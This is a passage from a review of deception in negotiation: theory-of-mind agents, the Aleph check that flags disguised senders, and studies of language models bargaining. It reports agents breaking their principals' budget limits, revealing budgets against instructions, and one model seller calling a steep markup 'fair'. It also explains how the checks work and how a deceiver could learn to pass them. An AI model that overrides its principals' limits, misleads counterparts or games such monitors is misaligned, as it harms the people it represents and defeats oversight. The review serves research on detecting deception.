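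In a later version of the game, two players each make one offer to a third, who picks the better one or refuses both. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, let the agents practise for 1,000 rounds and varied how much changed between games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a first-order agent gained 16.8 points against a zero-order rival, and a zero-order agent in the same position gained 14.8. When all three changed every game, the first-order agent gained 22 points and the zero-order agent gained 0. A supplier that sells the same product to the same customers may therefore learn most of what it needs from their past answers, without modelling their thinking.

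Third-order reasoning, which is close to DoM 2, brought some further advantage, but fourth-order reasoning brought none. Much of the benefit also went to another player. In the unchanging game, when both rivals moved from zero-order to second-order reasoning, their gains fell from 15 to 14.4 points each, while the third player's rose from 21.4 to 28.1. Each rival expected the other to make a good offer and tried to beat it. All the players could see each other's goals, so these results concern the value of predicting others more than of detecting deception.

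The benefits of deeper reasoning must also outweigh the resources it uses. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) analyses a population in which sophisticated cognition is costly but sometimes lets individuals deceive simpler ones about their preferences and intentions. Under fairly mild assumptions, an outcome that is efficient for the group is stable if and only if an individual's gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Raising the cost of deceiving people could therefore protect cooperation even if nobody became more suspicious.

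### Bluffing and suspicion between people

Human bluffers also imitate harmless players. Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010), in *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*, sorted players into three types by how much they manipulated their partner's beliefs. The most deceptive players mimicked the signals of a more benign type.

*The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, a later study of 76 people, describes the game. In each of 60 rounds, the buyer learns the value of an imaginary object, from 1 to 10, and suggests a price to the seller. The seller then names a price. If this price is below the object's value, they trade. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The players get no feedback between rounds.

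The buyer's suggestion is cheap talk, but a seller would earn more if it could rely on it. If all values are equally likely, a seller who ignores the suggestions does best by always charging 5, which earns 2.5 points a round on average. A seller who knew the true value could charge 1 less than that value and average 4.5, a difference of 120 points over 60 rounds.

A buyer who always suggested 2 would soon look suspicious. But a buyer could suggest 7 when the object is worth 2, and 3 when it is worth 9. Over many rounds, the seller would see a mix of high and low suggestions, much like an honest buyer's. The high suggestions cost the buyer very little, because there was almost nothing to gain in those rounds. The disguised sender's generous opening offer works in much the same way.

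*Distinct contributions of the amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus to suspicion* (2012), a companion study by the same researchers, examined the seller's side. It separated a seller's baseline suspicion, which comes from the situation, from the suspicion that a particular buyer's suggestions arouse. Amygdala activity correlated with baseline suspicion, and activity in the parahippocampal cortex correlated with the uncertainty that the buyer's suggestions created from round to round. The less credible the buyers seemed, the more strongly parahippocampal activity followed this uncertainty.

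The distinction also helps explain the DoM 2 receiver's mistake. It always assumes that the sender is either disguised or random, and the offers it sees can only shift its belief between those two. A human seller can start out wary and relax if a buyer's suggestions seem believable. But without feedback, a seller who wrongly distrusts an honest buyer cannot discover the error.

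## Can a weaker bargainer protect itself from a stronger one?

A DoM 0 receiver can't work out what a disguised DoM 1 sender is doing, but it may notice that the sender doesn't behave like any type it can model. Alon and colleagues compare this to ants guarding a colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards don't need to understand the disguise if they notice that the newcomer eats but never works. The Aleph mechanism similarly compares the sender's behaviour with every type the receiver can model. If none fits, the receiver abandons its model and refuses all further offers.

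### Why updating beliefs isn't enough

Bayes' rule only compares types with one another. A random sender has about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of making any particular sequence of six offers. If each threshold sender has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the same sequence, a receiver that started with equal beliefs becomes 97 per cent sure that the sender is random. It would be just as sure if the real sender were none of these types, because its beliefs must add up to 100 per cent and most of that goes to the type that fits the offers least badly.

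Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, point out that such beliefs measure how likely the types are relative to each other, but not whether any of them is correct. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that all the probability can settle on an almost arbitrarily wrong model, as long as that model assigns some probability to what actually happened.

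Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead treat a model of another agent as a hypothesis to test. Their algorithm samples actions from the model, scores them alongside the agent's real actions, and rejects the model if the real actions' score is too extreme. The Aleph mechanism runs a similar test for each type separately, with one check on the offers and another on the reward.

### Checking the offers

Suppose a sender offers 0.4, then 0.2 in each of the next five rounds. A random sender is exactly as likely to make these offers as to make 0.7, 0, 0.3, 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so a receiver using Bayes' rule has no reason to doubt that the sender is random. But very few sequences are this repetitive. A random sender makes 4.8 different offers in six rounds on average, and the chance that its last five are all the same is 1 in 14,641. Information theorists would say that the sequence isn't typical of a random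 sender.

The simplest way to test this is to count how often each offer appears. If a type should make offer *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the sender has made it in a fraction *f*(*a*) of the rounds, the type passes when

|*f*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)| ≤ *δ* × *p*(*a*)

for every possible offer, where *δ* sets the tolerance. A random sender should offer 0.2 in 9 per cent of rounds, and this one has done so in 83 per cent, so the random type fails unless *δ* is above 8.

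But counting works badly in short games. With any *δ* below 1, a sender must make each of the eleven possible offers at least once to pass as random. That is impossible in six rounds, and even a truly random sender has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it in twelve. Alon and colleagues therefore let *δ* vary with the number of rounds played. Counting also assumes that a player's choices don't depend on what happened earlier, which isn't true of threshold senders.

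In the Ultimatum Game, the receiver uses compression instead. For each type, it simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each one, along with the real sequence, using gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. A type passes if the real sequence's compression ratio lies between the *δ* and 1 − *δ* percentiles of the simulated ones, which is the middle 80 per cent when *δ* is 0.1. A larger *δ* therefore tightens the compression check, although it loosens the counting check. "0.4, then 0.2 five times" takes less space to store than six unrelated offers, so a disguised sender that keeps repeating itself will eventually fall outside the range.

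### Checking the reward

For the reward check, the receiver simulates each type's offers and its own answers, then adds up what it would have earned so far. The type passes if the receiver's actual total lies between the *ω* and 1 − *ω* percentiles of the simulated totals. A larger *ω* is therefore stricter, although the paper states the opposite in a few places.

If the receiver accepts every offer in the invented sequence and *ω* is 0.1, the random type fails in round 4:

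| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Range allowed for a random sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 |

Both threshold types already fail in round 1 because they rarely open with an offer as high as 0.4. Alon and colleagues note that a designer could make the check respond only to rewards that are too low.

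The reward check becomes harder to pass as the game goes on. After *t* rounds, a random sender has offered an average total of 0.5*t*, and the lower limit is roughly

0.5*t* − 0.4√*t*.

A sender that always offers 0.2 falls behind the average by 0.3 a round and fails the reward check within about three rounds. One that always offers 0.4 falls behind by only 0.1 a round and would take about 16 rounds to fail, which is longer than the game lasts. The compression check could still catch this sender, because all its offers are the same.

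A type must pass both checks in every round. If it fails either one, the receiver rules it out for good, since the model assumes that players never change type. As long as at least one type survives, the receiver acts on its ordinary beliefs. In the published algorithm, it does so even if those beliefs favour a type that the checks have ruled out. Once no type survives, it refuses every offer until the game ends.

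### Why the sender has to see it coming

This response is a grim trigger, a policy of refusing all further cooperation after a violation. If the sender in the example kept offering 0.2 for all 12 rounds and the receiver accepted, the receiver would earn 2.6 and the sender 9.4. With the checks, the receiver stops after round 4, having earned 1.0 to the sender's 3.0. The receiver punishes the sender but gives up 1.6, more than half of what it would otherwise have earned.

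It gains only if the sender foresees the refusals and makes better offers to avoid them. To stay just inside the reward limit for all 12 rounds, the sender must give the receiver about 4.6 in total. It can then keep 7.4, which is much better than 3.0. If *p* is the chance that the sender foresees the refusals and adapts in this way, the checks raise the receiver's average earnings when

4.6*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) > 2.6,

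which means when *p* is above about 44 per cent.

In the simulations, the sender always foresees the refusals because it simulates the whole receiver, including its checks. The threat is also credible, because the Aleph receiver's program commits it to refusing. Alon and colleagues call this a commitment to "cut off its nose to spite both faces". A shop that privately resolves to drop a supplier after four bad months isn't protected this way, because the supplier doesn't know this and has no reason to change its prices.

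Even a well-known threat stops working at the end of the game. A sender could pass both checks for 11 rounds and then offer 0 in round 12, when the receiver has nothing left to withhold. Alon and colleagues accept that the mechanism should also guard against last-minute betrayal.

### Minimax in zero-sum games

A grim trigger makes no sense in a zero-sum game, where a player can't harm its opponent without benefiting itself, so the Aleph agent switches to minimax. It assumes the opponent will do whatever harms the agent most, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

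Alon and colleagues test this in the game with two possible payoff tables, where a DoM 1 row player deceives a naive opponent by choosing the row that suits the table that doesn't apply. When the first table applies, the top row pays the row player 4, 0 or 2, depending on which column the other player chooses, and the bottom row, which is the deceptive choice, pays 4, 0 or −2. But a DoM 2 column player recognizes the deception and chooses the last column, so the row player loses 2 in each round. The row player can't understand why, because it assumes that its opponent is at DoM 0, and it attributes the unexpected choices to noise.

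With the Aleph mechanism, the row player detects that the column player is not choosing as a DoM 0 player would. The rewards stay hidden until the end, so it has to rely on the first check, in the version that counts actions. That version suits this game because a DoM 0 column player's choices are almost completely predictable. The row player then switches to the top row, where its worst result is 0 instead of −2. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and from then on both players get 0.

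Minimax would not protect the receiver in the Ultimatum Game. The sender can offer 0, so the receiver's worst case is 0 whatever it plans to do. Minimax also leaves out what the sender loses if the receiver refuses.

### What happened in the simulations

When Alon and colleagues reran the 12-round game with *δ* at 0.1 and *ω* at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The DoM 1 senders still pretended to be random, but they now had to vary their offers instead of making only low ones. Eventually the receiver's total reward fell below the range, and the receiver stopped dealing. With *δ* raised to 0.3, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 set off the compression check after six rounds, and the ratio still fell.

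The ratio is a poor measure of how well the receiver did. In the invented example, breaking off after round 4 lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 3.0, but the receiver ends up with 1.0 instead of 2.6. The receiver's own earnings are a more useful measure, and whether they rose depended on the settings and the sender.

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of *δ* and *ω*, and compared the receiver's average reward with the 0.1 a round that a fully deceived receiver gets. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.1, most combinations helped, and the best doubled the reward to 0.2, but others cut it by more than half. A reward of 0.2 a round adds up to 2.4 over the game, far less than the 4.6 in the example, because the simulated senders eventually set off the checks instead of staying just within their limits.

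Against the sender with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 a round only when both settings were at 0.1. This sender values only what it keeps above 0.5 a round, so it can give away at most 6 over the whole game before it starts to lose. With *ω* at 0.3, it would have to give away about 5.4 to pass the reward check, which leaves it almost nothing to gain by continuing, so it provokes the refusals early. The threat works in that the sender's own reward falls sharply, but the receiver is also worse off.

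Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive", and it does most damage when the sender really is random. The receiver should earn 0.5 a round from such a sender by accepting everything, but it earned only about 0.4 even at the mildest settings. At strict settings, it wrongly rejected the sender almost every time. With *ω* at 0.3, the range covers only about the middle 40 per cent of totals, so a random sender will probably fall outside it in any given round, yet it must stay inside in every round to pass. The rate of false alarms fell below 50 per cent only when both settings were at their mildest.

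No single setting was best against all three senders, so the right balance depends on which senders the receiver expects to meet. Loose settings leave a deceiver room to exploit the receiver, while strict ones drive away harmless partners. With low values of both settings, the receiver gains roughly 0.1 a round from the mechanism against a disguised sender with a low threshold and loses roughly 0.1 a round against a random one. If it met only these two types, it would need to meet the disguised sender more often than the random one to gain overall.

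Alon and colleagues say that a designer can tune *δ* to reduce false alarms by simulating the types the receiver already models. The designer can't measure missed deceptions this way, because the deceiver isn't one of those types.

### Can the deceiver learn to pass?

A sender that knows how the checks work can plan around them. Alon and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. They concede that the mechanism doesn't make the deceiver reveal its type, and even encourages it to learn a new way to deceive.

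They reply that a sender has to give up some of its gains to pass the checks. A sender that behaved exactly like a random one would give away half of every sum and gain nothing from the disguise, so it has to depart from random behaviour somewhere. This is reasonable, but the checks can make deception much less harmful without making it unprofitable. In the example, a sender that stays just inside the limit keeps 7.4 of the 12 units and the receiver gets 4.6, while each would earn 3.5 without the disguise.

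The receiver could instead try to understand the deceiver by reasoning more deeply or by learning a new model from experience. Alon and colleagues warn that deeper reasoning could start an arms race that takes a lot of computation, and that an opponent who knows the receiver is learning can manipulate what it learns.

The receiver could also test the sender by refusing an offer to see what happens next. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that only watching and never probing can be a drawback of their method. The Aleph mechanism has the same limitation, and its designers leave active probing to future work.

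### Honest mistakes and wrong expectations

The checks show only that the sender's behaviour is unusual. Alon and colleagues assume that the reason is a difference in depth of mentalising, but they list several other possibilities. The sender may have made a mistake, or be more erratic than the receiver expects. The receiver may have started with the wrong idea of how ordinary senders behave.

Suppose a wholesaler's costs rise from 800 to 900 a delivery and it raises its price from 900 to 950. A shop that values each delivery at 1,000 now gains 50 instead of 100. If the shop's model doesn't allow for changing costs, its total gain will eventually fall below the expected range and it will permanently stop buying, even though the supplier still splits the surplus evenly. Alon and colleagues suggest that such false alarms could produce behaviour resembling paranoia even without over-mentalising.

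A simpler opponent can also trigger the mechanism, which reacts to any player that isn't exactly one level below the agent using it, even one the agent could easily understand. Alon and colleagues propose adding all the lower levels to the agent's list of opponent types, which should help most with agents deeper than the DoM 0 receiver.

To allow for honest mistakes, they propose measuring how badly the behaviour fits instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, so that a small departure needn't bring the full punishment. They also suggest that a warning might be enough if the players could talk, but they haven't tested either idea.

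The policy of total refusal grew out of research on anger in the trust game, in which an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to pay back. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) added irritation to an interactive POMDP model of that game. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* later used such a model. In it, a player with an irritability of 0.25 has a 25 per cent chance of acting irritated after one disappointing payment and a 50 per cent chance after two. A payment above expectations brings the chance back down to 25 per cent. An irritated player no longer plans, cares about fairness or models its partner.

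A receiver built this way could forgive a mistake, but it would also let a deceiver alternate good offers with bad ones. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* models irritability and irritation awareness as separate parameters. The distinction matters for deterrence because a partner who doesn't realise that someone is easily irritated won't try to avoid provoking them.

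### From the game to language models

Alon and colleagues suggest using a similar mechanism against manipulation by language models. It would compare a model's output with what is expected in that context and block anyone using the model to manipulate people. This is only a proposal. The paper's experiments all use simulated players in the two games, and Alon's 2026 summary of this research reports no test on language models either.

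The main difficulty is knowing how an honest bargainer would behave. In the game, the receiver can simulate an honest sender exactly, because there are only three types and eleven offers. A buyer negotiating with a language model would need to predict how an honest seller talks and sets prices with similar reliability, or false alarms could be even more common than in the simulations.

Nobody appears to have tested the Aleph mechanism on language models since. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of how AI agents misbehave, mentions it only as related work. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) takes a different approach, monitoring negotiations between language models by comparing the seller's private reasoning with the messages it sends. That could help a company check its own agent, but a buyer can't normally read the seller's reasoning.

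*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to work out what a deceiver wants others to believe. It uses Avalon, a game in which two "Evil" players hide among three "Good" ones and sabotage the group's missions. The training data come from 250 games, mostly with dialogue written by language models, and include statements labelled with 37 tactics such as half-truths and reverse accusations. In 25 games kept back for testing, the best detector, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and matched Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between people, every trained version did better than the untrained model.

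This detector learns from examples of deception, whereas the Aleph mechanism needs only a model of honest players. The detector may therefore be better at recognising familiar tricks, while an Aleph-style check could in principle detect a new one. Avalon has no prices, so the results don't show whether the detector would protect a buyer.

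## How well do language models bargain in experiments?

### Ten rounds of the Ultimatum Game

Language models have played a game very similar to the simulated one. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) had 300 pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the Ultimatum Game. Each agent acted as a person whose age, job, income and other details came from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Guan and colleagues don't name the model that played this game, but they used Gemini 2.0 Flash for most of the paper's trust games.

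In a single round, the senders offered 41.0 per cent of the sum on average, almost exactly what people offer. Over ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9 per cent. Refusals peaked at 19.0 per cent in round 7, then dropped to around 2 per cent by the end.

Only the start of this pattern fits human behavior well, though Guan and colleagues consider the pattern human-like. In the study by Azar and colleagues, human senders also lowered their offers over time, but human receivers refused more often in the last round than in the first. The language models accepted nearly every offer in the last round, although about half of people would refuse offers that low.

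The senders also behaved differently from a simulated threshold sender, which opens near zero and raises its offer after each refusal. Their offers look more like those of a disguised sender, which opens with 0.4 and then offers less. But a sender that tries a slightly lower offer after each acceptance would produce the same pattern without deceiving anyone.

The simulated receivers refuse early, when there is still time to benefit. Suppose a refusal might raise all later offers from 0.3 to 0.4. In round 2 of 10, refusing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. In round 7, it breaks even only if success is certain. The late peak in refusals therefore looks more like a reaction to shrinking offers than an attempt to raise future ones.

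The language models wasted much less than the simulated agents. If offers fell steadily, a receiver earned roughly 2.7 to 3.3 over the game, depending on how many offers it refused. A DoM 0 receiver facing an undisguised threshold sender would refuse the first five offers and accept 0.5 in each of the other five rounds, so each player would earn 2.5.

### People, language models and an algorithm

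In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, and with an algorithm written for the game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing swaps, with three proposals each, and the other two accept or refuse. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both gain when the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one.

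In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 per cent across the versions, while the algorithm achieved 74 to 80 per cent. The algorithm proposes the swap with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain from the swap multiplied by the probability that someone will accept. It learns about the other players' values from their answers.

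People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The models also gave away early the chips they could have traded for more later. The algorithm asked for more chips than it offered, and although the other players often refused, it earned the most.

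Every group contained only one kind of player, which can hide the cost of being generous. Suppose each trade creates a gain of $1, and a generous agent keeps only 20 cents of it when it proposes. Two such agents who take turns proposing average 50 cents each. But if a generous agent accepts offers from a partner who keeps 80 cents when proposing, it gets 20 cents from every trade, whoever proposes. Qian and colleagues suspect that training on cooperative dialogue makes models concede, and warn that tougher opponents could exploit this, but their experiment didn't test either idea.

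### Different models against each other

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each pairing bargained over the same 600 products. For 400 of these, the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, and for the other 200 no price could suit both. The seller posted a price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and binding offers. The instructions included advice on tactics, such as opening ambitiously, so the results measure how well the models bargain with some coaching.

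The table gives each model's average share of the surplus when it reached a deal:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made large concessions to close the deal. It still had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 98.0 per cent as buyer and 95.6 per cent as seller.

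Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. In each round, it gave up 67 per cent of the gain it would have made at its last offer, compared with 47 per cent for o3. If both could pay at most 1,000 and opened at 600, Flash's next two offers would be 868 and 956, and o3's would be 788 and 888. Despite these larger concessions, Flash also had the lowest deal rate, at 86.4 per cent.

The mixed pairings confirm that a model's results against itself can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 kept 51.5 per cent of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, but only 38.2 per cent when it sold to o3. Flash got 11.6 per cent when it bought from o3.

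Bargaining theory predicts that when reservation prices are private, some worthwhile deals will fail, mostly where the surplus is small. These models missed between 2 and 14 per cent of worthwhile deals on average, far fewer than the 44 per cent lost in the uniform double auction, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the models had several rounds to talk and their limits came from different ranges. Flash's failures roughly fit the prediction. It closed 80 per cent of deals when buyers' limits were in the second-lowest fifth and 90 per cent when they were in the highest fifth, where there is usually more surplus to share.

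### Training, instructions and interface

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they reached deals less often. It also made their share more even across cheap and expensive products, including against opponents they hadn't met in training.

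The models then trained by reinforcement learning, bargaining against GPT-4.1. A model tried the same negotiation eight times, and training made the choices from its better attempts more likely. Deal rates recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus they had gained. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. A model trained this way learns to close deals even when holding out would be better.

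Instructions can change results without any training. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, a 2025 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, people competed by writing instructions for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. The entrants chose their own styles, so these results are correlations. Still, they suggest that an agent can be friendly and hold its price, and that Flash's problem in the round robin was its concessions rather than its friendliness.

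How a program connects a model to the negotiation also matters. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2026 models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, as buyers facing a simulated seller. In an ordinary chat, the model reasons before each message, but the program discards that reasoning afterwards. In the new set-up, the model sends each message as a tool call, the kind of command it would use to run a search, and receives the seller's reply as the result. Its earlier reasoning stays available.

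The study scores a price as 0 if it is halfway between the two sides' target prices and 1 if it equals the buyer's target. The average score rose from 0.51 to 0.73 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.51 for DeepSeek. If the buyer is aiming for 800 and the seller for 1,000, Qwen's improvement is like paying 827 instead of 849. Both models reached agreement slightly less often, but still in more than 90 per cent of negotiations. Keeping the earlier reasoning in an ordinary chat didn't help Qwen as much. A ranking of models may therefore partly reflect the software around them.

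### Against trained people

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite American business school bargained with GPT-5, a model released in August 2025. In one exercise, the student was always the seller of a property and GPT-5 was always the buyer. GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average in 68 completed deals, but that share would include any advantage the exercise gave the buyer.

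In the second exercise, students took either side of a seven-issue job negotiation against GPT-5, just after being coached in this type of negotiation. In the 40 completed deals, the students got 53.8 per cent of the gains and GPT-5 got the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 is therefore at least a match for trained students, but its clear win came in haggling over a single price.

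For the job offer, GPT-5 also had a planning aid, which recorded what the other side seemed to want and set a goal for each round. *PieArena* tested this aid by having models negotiate a different job offer with copies of themselves. The aid raised the joint gain for pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75 to 86 per cent of the maximum possible, and for pairs of GPT-5 from 96 to 97 per cent. Pairs of students achieved 87 per cent without it. Weaker models seem to benefit from a prompt to consider the other side's interests, which the strongest models do unprompted.

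The newer models are also much better at arithmetic. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 got its calculations right every time, and GPT-4.1 only 5.4 per cent of the time.

Training a model to give responses that people approve of may make it worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each pairing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version that had this further training. They measured how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions by people in repeated games, using the probabilities it gave to answers such as "accept" and "reject". In the bargaining game, the base model predicted better in 75 of 79 valid comparisons.

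The models trained to give answers people approve of predicted better in the first round, and did worse only as the players built up a history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that these models expect people to behave as they should, while real people bluff, retaliate and return favours. A model that is selling and expects a reasonable reply could misjudge a buyer who is still annoyed about an earlier offer. But predicting someone's choices is different from bargaining well with them. GPT-5 has had this kind of training and still beat the students on price.

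### The cost of a weaker agent

If a shopper and a shop both use agents, one may have a much better model than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated this with nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3. The agents bargained over real electronics, vehicles and properties. The buyer and seller both knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

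When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1 per cent. The average payment rose by about 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 or the small model Qwen2.5-7B replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, and fell by 14.1 per cent when GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller.

This 14.1 per cent is a fall in price, though the paper describes it as lost profit. Profit would fall by much more. Suppose a product has a list price of 100 and costs the seller 70. A strong seller gets 93.9, for a profit of 23.9. If the price is 14.1 per cent lower, the seller gets 80.6 and makes 10.6, less than half as much. The price figures come from 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pair of models compared, so they leave out any sales that a weaker agent lost.

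The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's model did. Switching the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while switching the buyer's model changed it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. This may not be true in general, because in the round robin by Bergemann and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst buyers' shares was 23 points, almost as large as the 27-point gap between sellers.

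### Broken budgets and deadlock

An agent can also agree to something its principal has forbidden. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers using Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and those using GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for o3. The problem was worst when the budget was small. Sellers also sold below cost, most often when the buyer's budget was 20 per cent below the wholesale price. In those negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5 per cent of the time.

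A tough opponent can make such mistakes more likely. In the round robin, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 2.3 per cent of the negotiations where no deal could suit both sides. That share rose to 11.5 per cent when the buyer was o3. But o3 sellers never sold below their limit to o3 buyers in such negotiations.

Large budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers with a budget above the list price told the seller how much they could spend, although they had instructions to reveal this only if necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer paid more than the list price. Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. But the agents also seem to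 have treated a spending limit as a price worth paying, even though a person who lets an agent spend up to 1,200 on a phone listed at 1,000 doesn't want to pay 1,200.

Other negotiations ended in deadlock, which *The Automated but Risky Game* defines as using all 30 rounds without agreeing or walking away. Weaker buyers with small budgets deadlocked most, especially Qwen2.5-7B, and often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. A refusal in the iterated Ultimatum Game reduces the surplus, but another round here didn't, so the buyers had little reason to stop.

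### Purpose-built negotiators

More recent experiments show that small language models still struggle against software designed for bargaining. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargained over prices. A matching procedure then paired them, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier and carriers preferring the highest-paying shipper. Nine open language models from the older Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, competed against three other programs.

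The two strongest programs were one that calculates which offer has the highest expected value and one that learned by imitating offers. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with these two, and the other four were inconclusive. As carriers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B found a customer every time, but they charged an average of $113 and $136 less than the route's reference price. The imitation-trained carrier also found a customer every time, while charging $69 more than the reference price. A high deal rate can therefore just mean that an agent charges too little.

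Llama 3.3 70B did much better, with the highest average profit of any shipper in this comparison ($1,264), although its lead could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner only 2.5 per cent of the time because its replies usually hit the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics card, so its result reflects the hardware rather than its ability to bargain.

### Missed agreements

Models can also miss a deal because the one making the offer doesn't account for how the others will respond. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this in a game resembling an Ultimatum Game with two receivers. Three players, all using Qwen3-Next-80B, represent different groups. One requests a plan, another chooses one plan to put to a vote, and all three must approve it. If anyone votes no, each group gets a fallback payoff.

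In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer and 42 to each of the other two players. The proposer offered a plan worth 77 to itself, 33 to the player making the request and 71 to the third player. The player making the request would have received 9 points less than under the fallback, so it voted no and the proposer ended up with 41. Another plan, worth 57, 47 and 50 respectively, would have left all three better off than the fallback. A proposer using backward induction would have foreseen the no vote and offered that plan instead.

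Ali ran 60 such games twice, with the same payoffs and the same reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. In one version, the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. This raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31. Across both versions, voters approved all 37 plans that helped every group and rejected all 83 that would have harmed one, so the failures came from the proposals.

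The count may not have led the proposer to reason about the votes, because the proposer could succeed by picking any plan marked with a three. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan in about 30 of the 60 games.

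## Do language-model bargainers lie, and do they believe lies?

To measure honesty, researchers have to compare what an agent says about its limit with its real limit. A good price doesn't prove that a buyer lied, because the buyer may have refused to pay more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made this comparison for five recent models and for a small model that they trained to make money.

In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price of $1.29 offers its goods at $1.95, 51 per cent more, and calls this a fair price. Fairness is a matter of opinion, so the claim isn't strictly false, but a buyer who doesn't know the reservation price could easily think that $1.95 is close to cost.

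### Four information conditions

The agents play the sealed-bid double auction for up to six rounds and send a message with each bid or ask. The goods are ten cheap items such as rice, salt and bananas. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit falls between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so there is always a price both can accept.

Each model bargained with a copy of itself 80 times in each of four conditions, which differed in who knew whose limit. GPT-5.2 then read the messages alongside the true limits and scored them. It rated honesty on the scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), and credulity from 0 (ignores or questions everything) to 4 (trusts the other side even against its own interest). The table gives the range of averages across the five models:

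| Who knows what | Buyer's share of surplus | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both limits | 50–56% | not scored | not scored |
| Only the seller knows both | 58–70% | seller 1.0–1.3 | buyer 2.3–2.6 |
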